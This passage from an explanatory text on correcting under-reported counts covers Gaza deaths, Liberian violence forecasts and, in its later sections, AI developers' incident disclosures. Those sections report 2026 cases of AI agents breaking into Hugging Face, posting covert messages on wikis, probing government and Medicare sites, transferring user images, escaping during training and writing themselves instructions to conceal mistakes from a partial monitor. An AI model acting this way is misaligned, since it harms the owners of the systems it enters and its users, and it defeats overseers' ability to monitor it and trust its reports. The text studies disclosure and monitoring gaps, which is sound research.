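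Other weaknesses could make the survey's total too low. It could not include families in which nobody survived, and it treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. Interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned people who had fled those areas. If those who stayed behind faced greater danger, the total could be 7 to 27 percent higher. The ministry's count is therefore probably too low, but the size of the shortfall is less certain.

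### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they may explain the gap or show where to look next.

1. Align the definitions, dates and places. Researchers should convert both sources to the same kinds of death and the same period before calculating a percentage. If they have to assume something to do this, as with the Gaza dates, they should try other assumptions too.
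2. Compare subgroups, such as regions, months, causes of death and field teams. If the gap is about the same everywhere, a wrong population figure or a general reporting problem is more likely. If it is concentrated in a few places, researchers should look at what was different about the interviewing or record-keeping there.
3. Work out what each source implies about a third record, such as hospital admissions or death certificates. The test should use the low end of the estimate as well as the middle, and it should allow for gaps in the third record.
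4. Trace a random sample of the deaths that appear in only one source. This is the slowest check and the most direct.

Suppose researchers trace 100 deaths that families reported but that are not on the official list. Neighbours and burial records confirm 70, 20 are duplicates or deaths outside the period, and 10 remain unresolved. So between 70 and 80 percent of the unmatched reports are real deaths missing from the list, and the rest are errors in the survey. A reverse record check with families of people on the official list would show how often the survey misses deaths.

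Tracing requires names, so researchers have to plan for it before the interviews begin. They can ask each family for permission to record the name of the person who died and keep the names separate from the other answers.

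## Using corrected counts in forecasts

Suppose a town's annual crime survey finds 20 robberies one year and 36 the next, which looks like an 80 percent rise. But the town rewrote the questions between the two surveys, and record checks show that the share of robberies reported in the survey rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The true number of robberies therefore rose from about 20 / 0.4 = 50 to 36 / 0.6 = 60, or 20 percent. A forecaster who assumed another 80 percent rise would expect about 65 reported robberies in the third year. If neither the crime rate nor the questions change again, 36 is a better guess.

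### The thinning model

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) sets out the standard model behind this correction. Incidents happen at random at an average rate of L a year, and each has a chance p of appearing in the reports. The reports then also arrive at random, at an average rate of

reports per year = L × p

Statisticians call this thinning, because reporting drops some incidents at random and leaves a sparser version of the same series.

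Reports alone show only the product of the true count and the reporting rate, p. An average of 36 reports fits 60 robberies with a reporting rate of 0.6, but also 90 with a rate of 0.4 or 45 with a rate of 0.8. The forecaster has to get p from somewhere else, such as a reverse record check. Some researchers have tried to estimate it from how counts rise and fall over time, but this is risky. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that, in one common model of disease counts, a constant reporting rate below 1 produces the same pattern as complete reporting of a disease whose past cases influence later ones for longer. The estimate of p therefore depends on what the researcher assumes about the disease.

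Duplicate reports can sometimes supply the missing information. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the first report of a problem as proof that it exists and later reports to measure how fast people report it. Suppose each fallen tree blocks a street for ten days and, after the first report of a tree, more reports arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day. The chance that nobody reports a tree in ten days is e<sup>−0.1 × 10</sup>, or 37 percent, so the reporting rate is 63 percent. The method assumes that people keep reporting at the same rate after someone else has done so. It is of little use for robberies, which usually have one victim and one report.

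### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Suppose the town's second record check found that respondents mentioned 60 of 100 known robberies. The 95 percent interval for the reporting rate is about 0.50 to 0.70. Dividing the 36 reported robberies by each end of that interval gives a corrected count of 51 to 72.

That range is too narrow for a forecast, because it leaves out chance. Even if the underlying rate L never changed, the number of reports would typically vary by about six from year to year, the square root of 36. The record check's standard error is 0.049, and the two relative errors combine as

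√(1/36 + (0.049/0.6)²) ≈ 0.186

Multiplying and dividing 60 by e<sup>1.96 × 0.186</sup>, or 1.44, gives a 95 percent interval for L of about 42 to 86 robberies a year. Most of the width comes from the small number of reports, so a bigger record check would barely narrow the interval. With 3,600 reports, most of the width would come from the uncertainty in p. Neither calculation allows for bias, such as the bias from a record check that tested only robberies known to the police.

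The 20 percent rise is just as uncertain. Even if the forecaster knew both reporting rates exactly, counts of 20 and 36 would be consistent with any change from a fall of about 30 percent to a doubling.

Dividing by p causes another problem when a forecaster uses one week's count to predict the next. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) examines this problem in epidemics. Suppose the expected number of cases each week is 5 plus 0.8 times the previous week's number, and 40 percent of cases get reported. A forecaster who estimates the 0.8 from reported cases will get about 0.52, because random gaps in reporting weaken the correlation between weeks. Dividing every count by 0.4 corrects the average but leaves the 0.52 unchanged, since it scales both weeks equally, so the forecaster will expect outbreaks to fade sooner than they do.

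It is safer to fit the raw reports with a model that covers both how incidents occur and how they are reported. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) treats each reported count as a lower bound and includes the uncertainty about unreported incidents in its results. This assumption holds only if the count contains no false reports.

### Forecasting violence in 242 Liberian communities

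Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014), in *Predicting Local Violence*, tested whether they could forecast violence in rural Liberia from interviews, where police and press records are poor. They surveyed 242 towns and villages in three counties. County officials had nominated these places for a dispute-resolution programme because disputes seemed unusually likely there, so the results may not apply to more peaceful places.

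In the first two rounds, for 2008 and 2010, interviewers questioned about 20 randomly chosen residents of each community and four leaders, typically the town chief and leaders of women, young people and minorities. In the third round, for 2012, only leaders answered the questions about violence. They said whether any of seven events had happened in the past 12 months: a violent strike or protest, a violent confrontation between tribes, a murder, a rape, a serious fight with weapons, the beating or killing of a suspected witch, or a trial by ordeal. When leaders disagreed, the researchers used the most common answer.

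A community counted as violent if at least one of the seven had happened, whatever the number or severity of the incidents. By this measure, 90 communities were violent in 2008, 42 in 2010 and 40 in 2012.

The researchers used four types of statistical model to learn which of 56 risk factors from 2008 predicted violence in 2010. They then used the 2010 risk factors to predict violence in 2012, and published their predictions in November 2012. Interviewers did not start asking about 2012 until February 2013, so nobody could adjust the predictions to fit the answers. The researchers made some small technical changes afterwards, the last of which raised the share of violent communities flagged by their main model from 85 to 88 percent.

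That model was a lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. It kept five: whether a minority tribe was represented in the town's leadership, the town's population, the share of residents who thought other tribes violent, the share who belonged to the largest ethnic group, and the share who contributed to public facilities. IPA's *Predicting Local Violence in Liberia*, a summary by the organisation that ran the survey, explains that the researchers deliberately made the models over-predict, because missed violence can cost lives while a false alarm wastes resources. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

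| | Violence reported in 2012 | None reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the model** | 35 | 157 | 192 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 40 | 202 | 242 |

The model flagged 35 of the 40 violent communities, or 88 percent, but it also wrongly flagged about 4.5 peaceful communities for each violent one it flagged correctly. It classified 33 percent of all communities correctly. Predicting peace everywhere would have been correct for 83 percent of communities but would have missed all 40 violent ones.

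The 88 percent is weak evidence of skill, because the model flagged 192 communities, or 79 percent of the total, and a random choice of 192 would have included about 32 of the 40 violent ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is a better measure because it does not depend on how many communities the model flags. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen violent community a higher risk than a randomly chosen peaceful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the lasso scored 0.65. With only 40 violent communities, the approximate 95 percent interval is 0.55 to 0.75, so the model probably had some skill. The journal version, *Predicting local violence* (Blair, Blattman and Hartman, 2017), reports AUCs of 0.65 to 0.74, depending on the definition of the outcome.

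A forecast that simply listed the 42 communities with violence in 2010 would have caught 15 of the 40 with violence in 2012 and raised 27 false alarms. About 36 percent of the listed communities had violence in 2012, compared with 18 percent of those the lasso flagged. A peacekeeping force that could visit only a few dozen places might prefer the simple list, although the lasso might do as well if it flagged only the 42 communities it ranked riskiest.

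### If the leaders misreported

Blair and colleagues warn that forecasters who rely on news reports or official statistics risk "modeling the bias rather than the underlying patterns". They consider their own data more accurate because they asked several people in each community and interviewed leaders again about the incidents they had reported. The leaders generally stood by their reports. After the 2010 round, the team had the resources to check only collective violence (violent protests and clashes between tribes).

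The researchers say these checks minimise both under-reporting and over-reporting. But the checks are much better at finding false reports than unreported incidents, because a leader who kept quiet about a murder would not have been asked about it again. The team also could not compare the answers with a conflict database, because most of the incidents were too small and Liberian news organisations had little presence outside the capital. An earlier validation of Liberian men's answers about their own behaviour found little concealment, but a chief may have different reasons to hide violence in his town.

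The rule for combining leaders' answers also affects how many incidents are missed or falsely reported. If each of four leaders has a 60 percent chance of mentioning a rape, independently of the others, at least three will mention it in 48 percent of cases and they will split evenly in another 35 percent. Counting a rape whenever at least one leader mentions it would catch 97 percent. But if each leader also had a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting violence in a peaceful community, this rule would produce about 37 false reports among 202 peaceful communities, nearly as many as the 40 violent ones.

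If leaders' omissions are unrelated to the risk factors, they mostly make the forecast look worse than it was. Suppose leaders in another 20 communities concealed violence in 2012 and the model had flagged 18 of them. It would have caught 53 of 60 violent communities, still 88 percent, but with 2.6 false alarms for each correct one instead of 4.5. Its accuracy would rise from 33 to 40 percent. Random errors in the risk factors would do more damage because they would make real relationships harder to detect.

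If leaders' omissions were related to the risk factors, the forecast could look more accurate than it was. Minority representation in the town's leadership was the lasso's strongest predictor of violence. Blair and colleagues suggest that towns may have adopted power-sharing in response to past conflict, but leaders in such towns may also be more willing to admit to violence. The model would then partly predict which leaders admit to violence, and it would score better on the 2012 test as a result, because the outcome data came from the same kind of leaders. Researchers could detect this error only with a record that did not depend on those leaders.

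A change in wording also affected the data. The 2008 survey asked about "serious fights", while the later ones specified weapons, and the number of communities reporting a fight fell from 43 to nine. With fights excluded, the share of violent communities still fell from 29 percent in 2008 to 16 percent in 2010, so the wording does not explain the whole decline.

### Richer records in Colombia and Indonesia

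The Liberian study had only three rounds of interviews. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019) used annual records from Colombia and Indonesia, covering well over a decade, and hundreds of possible predictors. The Indonesian records came from 120 local newspapers. The Colombian records came from 25 major newspapers and a network of Catholic priests, who reported from remote areas and whom both sides often accepted as negotiators. The study combined several models to predict violence one year ahead.

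| What the models predicted | AUC, Indonesia | AUC, Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| At least one incident | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Five or more incidents | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| A sharp rise since the previous year | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The models' good scores for sharp rises come mostly from identifying which places were prone to them. In Indonesia, predictors that did not change over time scored 0.84 on their own, even though they cannot show which year will be worse. When Blattman and colleagues tried to predict how far each place would depart from its own past average, the models explained about 1 percent of the variation in Indonesia and none in Colombia.

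An early-warning system built on these models would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 96 percent of the sharp rises in Indonesia, the models also flagged about two-thirds of all other cases. Sharp rises happened in only about 3 percent of cases, so the models raised roughly 20 false alarms for each correct one.

The researchers suggest several explanations. The timing of violence may be largely accidental, the records may be too short, or important causes, such as a loss of trust between groups, may be hard to measure. A forecast can also turn out wrong because a government acts on it, sending troops to a risky area and preventing the violence. Some rises happen by chance. A Colombian municipality with a constant risk and an average of five recorded incidents a year would see a rise of four or more, which counts as sharp in the study, in about 13 percent of years.

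Uneven press coverage, which distorted the Afghan data, may also have contributed to this pattern. A model can learn to predict which districts newspapers cover well, and changes in coverage from year to year can look like changes in violence. The study did not measure how much either effect mattered.

### Writing a question about incidents

A forecaster needs to know whether a question is about incidents or reports of them. Suppose the town's true rate stays at 60 robberies a year and the question is whether the survey will find more than 40. With a reporting rate of 0.6, the expected number of reports is 36, and the chance of more than 40 is about 22 percent. If the town improves its questions again and the reporting rate rises to 0.8, the expected number is 48 and the chance is about 86 percent, although robbery is no more common. The same thing can happen with a newspaper tally or the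 yearly totals in AI incident databases.

A good question should therefore settle the following points:

- The source, including which table or dataset to use.
- The definition of an incident, the unit of counting, and the place and period.
- Whether the answer depends on reported or estimated incidents. For estimates, the question should name the organisation and the method, because different methods can give totals as far apart as 48,000 and 69,000 deaths in Peru.
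- The date on which someone will read the figure, and whether later reports or corrections count. If a fifth of reports arrive after that date, an expected 36 becomes about 29.
- What happens if the source changes its reporting rule or stops publishing.

Suppose researchers plan to repeat the Liberian survey for 2027. A bad question would be: "Will violence in rural Liberia get worse?" It names no source or starting level, and forecasters could disagree about whether a rise in reported rapes means more violence or more willingness to talk. A better version would be:

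> Will more than 40 of the 242 communities in the Liberian survey count as violent in 2027? A community counts as violent if its leaders' most common answer is yes for at least one of the seven types of violence in the 2012 questionnaire, with ties counting as no. The violence must have happened there in 2027. The answer depends on reported violence, not corrected for under-reporting, in the survey's public dataset as it stands on 30 September 2028. The question is void if no dataset is public by then, if the dataset omits any of the 242 communities, or if the survey changes its violence questions or how it selects leaders.

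Voiding the question is simple but wastes the forecasts. If the researchers expect to change the wording, they could use the old version in a randomly chosen half of the communities and the new version in the rest, as the US crime survey did in 1992. Forecasters could then predict whether more than 20 of the 121 communities with the old wording will count as violent.

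## How AI developers' incident reports compare with outside records

AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as using websites or running code, with little human direction. In 2026, agents repeatedly reached computer systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. Most were in training or testing at the time, so the developers had the fullest record of what they did. But the agents also left traces on other people's systems, and outsiders could compare those traces with the developers' disclosures.

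### Who made each case public

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects many of these cases from developers' disclosures, government reports, victims' accounts and independent investigations. The table combines this record with dates from other investigators and the press.

| Case | When it happened (2026) | When the developer knew | Who made it public first | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
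| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack |
| OpenAI agents posted on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | Probably by late June | Outside researchers, 4 September | The wiki's edit history |
| OpenAI agents posted on other sites | May–July | Unknown | Outside investigators, by 9 September | Text left on the sites |
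| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | Australian government, September | Unknown |
| Agents left traces in web-scanner records | From 6 March at the latest | Unknown | Transluce, 23 September | Stored scans |
| OpenAI agents probed US government sites | Between March and September | By 25 September | OpenAI, 25 September | Web-archive and scanner records |
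| An OpenAI agent escaped during training | 20 September | Within minutes | OpenAI, 25 September | None known |
| Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests | Three before 30 July, a fourth before 9 September | By the same dates | Anthropic | A public software registry, for one case |
| Agents took unsanctioned actions in UK government tests | 25–28 July | Unknown | UK AI Security Institute | The institute's records of each run |

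Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, could have given a full account of the Hugging Face breach alone. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But when Hugging Face announced the breach, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. METR, an independent evaluation group, later found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages inside OpenAI's systems and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

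When OpenAI "knew" depends on whether early warning signs count. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that an internal team saw problematic behaviour by agents in late May. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California alleges in a lawsuit that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that OpenAI thought the activity was part of a capability test. Both signs came before the breach, so the company could have missed a warning before there was an attack to report.

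collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the past decade, so there was little human activity to confuse with the agents'. The record is incomplete because the wiki software does not save very short edits and some deleted pages cannot be recovered. The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI employees found out about the posts, and that the agents' activity collapsed a day later because the company stepped in. If so, OpenAI knew about the posts more than two months before the researchers published their findings.

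Other investigators then looked for the same text and usernames elsewhere. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reviewed findings from six individuals or groups, each of which had found more than 10 undisclosed sites. One researcher counted 18, and one group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim. Many of the investigators started from the same wiki and searched for the same strings of text, so their lists are almost certainly dependent, and capture-recapture would probably underestimate the total number of sites.

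### Eighty-four days

On 10 September, OpenAI told the government agency Services Australia that one of its AI agents had entered a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, 84 days earlier. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the agent had access to non-public files, although officials said the portal holds statistics, not individual medical information.

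The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the event and the time it then took to tell the agency. The two public dates don't show how long each took. OpenAI's monitoring may have been slow and its notice prompt, if it discovered the event on day 80, or it may have discovered the event on day 2 and waited almost 12 weeks to report it.

Some events come to light only when somebody searches old records. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), a report for the AI oversight lab Transluce, examined scans stored by a web security service. It found agent activity on 6 March 2026 and less certain signs from November 2025. Before the report, the earliest known case had begun on 5 May, when agents targeted RubyGems, a repository of shared software. The scans had existed for more than six months before the report appeared.

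The March date applies to AI agents in general. Cable and colleagues link only some of the activity to OpenAI, including two of the three hacking attempts they found. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists one later case in which the model and operator are both unknown, and another involving MiniMax M3, GLM 5 and Grok 4.5, among others. An outside record without a developer's name cannot confirm or contradict any developer's report.

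A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added cases from a Portuguese web archive. One target was the Civil Rights Data Collection, the source of the mistaken school-shooting figures. Cable and colleagues found no instance of agents obtaining non-public information. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes a separate investigation by the forensics firm Asymmetric Security, which counted 55 organisations whose sites OpenAI's agents had accessed between March and 20 September. Most of the data these agents collected was also public. The severity threshold determines how many of these visits belong in an incident count, just as it determines whether a crime survey counts a shove.

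### Incidents that only the developer could see

Many incidents leave no trace outside the company. Of the 16 entries in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table of incidents, eight are sourced only to the developer's own report. In one of them, OpenAI's models wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes during training. A monitor that covered 20 percent of the samples detected the behavior six weeks later. Outsiders would have had no record to search if OpenAI had not reported it.

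On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. Deschide.md, a news site relaying a BBC report, adds that the users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepted that this was not an appropriate use of the data. Someone who found one of these images online would have had no obvious way to tell where it came from.

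OpenAI described its agents' activity on US government sites the same day. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying there was an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. The company was acting under outside pressure, since Transluce had published its first report two days earlier and the Australian government had just announced the Medicare case.

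The escape on 20 September is a better example of prompt disclosure. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected it within minutes, although the training run continued for another two hours. Five days later the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models.

Anthropic was also the first to report its own incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed three in which its Claude models had reached real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search of its transcripts had missed even though the company had the complete record and was looking for exactly this kind of event. Four known cases give little indication of how often such searches fail, but the missed incident shows that omissions can be accidental.

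Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as well as its count. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It attributed the incidents to Claude both times. A developer's report can therefore be good evidence that an incident happened but much weaker evidence of its cause.

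### Why disclosures came late

OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. As with hospitals, a developer may not have detected the incident, may not have thought it worth reporting, or may have kept it quiet.

Part of the delay arises because developers don't detect incidents when they happen. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Forlini does not say how much of that delay came before OpenAI discovered the incidents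 and how much came after.

OpenAI also seems to have set a high threshold for disclosure. When Reuters asked in early September about the undisclosed sites, the company said it had not identified other activity matching the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. It later used the term "agent spam" for unexpected behaviour such as posting information online. It also argued that some affected organisations might find nothing to worry about in the details.

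A third explanation comes from OpenAI, which said many victims had asked it not to publish details and that it wanted each organisation to decide whether and when to make its case public. This is a reasonable ground for withholding names, but it does not explain why OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki. Helmut Leitner, who hosts that wiki and five other affected ones, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. The company did not tell Reuters why it had not disclosed the activity.

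On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If it follows that rule, its published count will rise even if its agents behave no worse than before. A forecaster should treat that date as a break in the series, like the date a crime survey changes its questionnaire.

### 27 published, more than 80 known

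On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint compares this with the 27 such incidents the company had reported publicly.

If the 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had published at most about 34 percent of the incidents it knew of. The published share of all such incidents would be lower still, because OpenAI could not publish incidents it had not detected. Both counts come from OpenAI, so neither share is a match rate. The comparison is closer to comparing the harm events that hospitals had captured with the few they passed on to regulators.

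The 34 percent figure is also uncertain. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has tested them. Not all of the 80 incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about the full set, so outsiders cannot check what was counted as one incident. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or 700, depending on whether attacks or agents are counted. OpenAI had already published its 53 image transfers, but the public total is only 27, so it cannot count each transfer separately. If the total of 80 does, the two totals are not comparable.

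OpenAI disputes the suggestion of concealment. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri says in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including technical and independent reports. He adds that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

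### Why these cases give no reporting rate

Developers published first in three of the table's nine cases. The table includes only cases that somebody noticed and published, so it can't show what share of all incidents developers report. It would look the same whether these nine were the only cases or 900 others had gone unnoticed.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Investigators learned to recognise the text that OpenAI's agents left behind, so they found more of them. A developer with few known incidents may have safer agents or agents that leave less recognisable traces, or fewer people may be looking for its agents. OpenAI has warned that its reports do not reflect how often such behaviour occurs, and Lemieux and Abouzeid say the same of their collection.

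Even a complete list of incidents that left traces on public websites would not be enough to calculate the share of all incidents that developers report. Developers have more reason to disclose incidents that outsiders could find anyway, so they would probably report a larger share of the listed incidents than of all incidents.

Only the UK AI Security Institute's tests come with a measure of exposure, meaning the number of runs. The institute, a government body, did 122 test runs, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or 8 percent (95 percent interval roughly 4 to 14 percent). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two over 35 runs.

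These numbers measure how often incidents occurred in the tests, not how often anyone reports them. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use either. Anthropic produced a similar kind of figure when it recreated its own incidents. Its newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. A developer can repeat a situation many times and count the results, but the count does not show how often the situation arises.

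### What companies tell their investors

Securities filings allow a larger and more systematic comparison, though they are a different kind of self-report. US rules require companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in these filings.

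*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a November preprint, compares company filings with public databases of AI incidents. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents recorded since 2016 and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They found filings from both before and after the incident in 1,901 cases.

They then sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. An AI model did most of the sorting, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on 100 incidents (kappa of 0.92). For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next regular filing. Afterwards, a report of the incident itself also counted as disclosure.

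| Type of risk disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The standard for a match is lenient. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The incident counts as disclosed because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk in its filings, although investors could not have learned about the student from them. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 percent, a type of risk that Alphabet had not mentioned in its filings.

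In their filings, the companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent. This is the closest the study comes to a match rate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier study that found incident-specific disclosure for 1.3 percent. The 1.7 percent figure does not mean that companies concealed the rest, because filings are not incident logs and a company may have described the same event in a blog post or to a safety regulator.

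The purpose of the filings probably explains much of the pattern. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, which can lose them customers and lead to lawsuits. They did so for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether this gap could arise just because some companies list more risks than others. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand for 29 percent of social harms, compared with 1 percent in the real data.

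Company size may also matter. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 8 of its 150 incidents (about 5 percent), and Tesla before 93 percent of its incidents. A fault in a driver-assistance system threatens a carmaker's main business, but one injured warehouse worker is unlikely to affect Amazon's share price. The researchers therefore treat an undisclosed risk as a gap in the public record rather than a breach of the law.

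The undisclosed share depends partly on how risks are categorized. With seven broad types of risk instead of 24, it falls from 50 to 42 percent. If a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure, it falls to 26 percent. It would rise if the filing had to describe something like the actual event. Disclosure has also become more common. In 2022, 68 percent of incidents fell under an undisclosed type of risk, compared with 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

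The study could not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies responsible for most of the cases in the earlier table, because they were private and did not file with the SEC. OpenAI is linked to more incidents in the databases than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### Incident databases as an independent record

Allmendinger and colleagues took their incidents from three collections. Editors compile two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news articles automatically. All three rely heavily on the press, so they are as independent of the developers as journalists are, and a database entry does not add confirmation to the article it is based on.

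An entry in an outside database can come from the developer itself. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. One of the 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. That entry is not an independent record, because it would not exist if OpenAI had stayed silent.

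Counts from the same search depend heavily on the unit of counting. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, both entries for 2024 and six of the 12 for 2025 described individual cases. The other 2025 entries included safety tests and broad reports, two of which covered so many people that they raised the estimated number of harms above 10,000.

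News coverage also determines which harms enter the databases. Mengesha and colleagues say the databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread ones. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, add that technical incidents in which nobody dies are unlikely to become news, and that an incident can take months to enter a database. One such incident, in which an agent posted thousands of messages on a forgotten wiki, reached the press only because researchers happened to find it.

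The totals have been rising quickly. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, and the OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The rise could reflect more attention, more use of AI or more harm per use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If spending measured use, incidents per use would have fallen by about 60 percent while the database's count rose by 55 percent. But spending is a crude measure, because the database also covers older kinds of AI and people who pay nothing.

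Mengesha and colleagues made a more careful attempt for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that conversations in the United States in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell as a share of these conversations from about 60 to 33 percent. To work out how much the independent record was missing, the researchers had to rely on OpenAI's self-reported figures for its own users, which they applied to other companies' chatbots too.

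Shaffer Shane and colleagues used posts on the social network X to test whether reported incidents were rising only because people were paying more attention to them. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts users had shared and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to deceive its user or pursue a goal against instructions. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. If attention had been the only cause, the two should have risen by similar amounts.

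The difference could still be due to growing use or to users posting screenshots more often, and some of those screenshots may be fake. But a user's post has an advantage over most of the other records, because it doesn't depend on the developer reporting the incident or an editor taking an interest in it.

Incident databases can establish a minimum number of incidents, provided that someone has removed the duplicates and false reports. If a developer's report omits an incident in the database, the developer should explain why. Even a report that matches the database perfectly may be incomplete, because the developer may have disclosed only incidents that newspapers had already covered.

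## Deciding whether the check will work for an AI developer

Comparing a developer's incident reports with outside records works only if outsiders could have recorded the same incidents. That depends on six conditions:

1. The incident leaves a trace outside the company, such as a post on a website or an entry in a victim's server log.
2. Someone the developer does not control keeps the trace long enough for a researcher to find it.
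3. The trace points to a particular developer. Hugging Face logged thousands of the intruder's actions without knowing whose model was behind them.
4. The developer and the record-keeper define an incident in the same way and count the same unit.
5. The developer reports incidents one by one, with dates and enough detail to match each of them to an outside record.
6. Someone knows the exposure, such as the number of model runs in which an incident could have occurred.

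A researcher can calculate a match rate without knowing the exposure. But if the number of incidents doubles in a year, the researcher needs the exposure to tell whether agents misbehaved at a higher rate or did more work.

The definition of an incident needs to specify how to count agents that act together. Lemieux and Abouzeid count one incident each time a single agent or a coordinated group breaks a rule. By that definition, the Hugging Face breach is one incident, not 700.

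The UK AI Security Institute's test found 10 affected runs out of 122. Few incident counts come with a known total number of runs, although the test's conditions were unlike ordinary use. Tests like this could also show how well a developer's monitoring system detects incidents. The institute knows what happened in every run, so if the system covered the same runs, its detection rate would be the share of the 10 affected runs that it flagged.

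### Five types of incident

The entries below are judgements about the typical case.

| | Intrusion into others' systems | Harm to users | Criminal misuse | Confined to training or testing | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside trace** | Usually | Often | Often | No | Seldom |
| **Independent keeper** | Victims, web archives | Users, hospitals, courts | Victims, police, banks | None | Sometimes the target |
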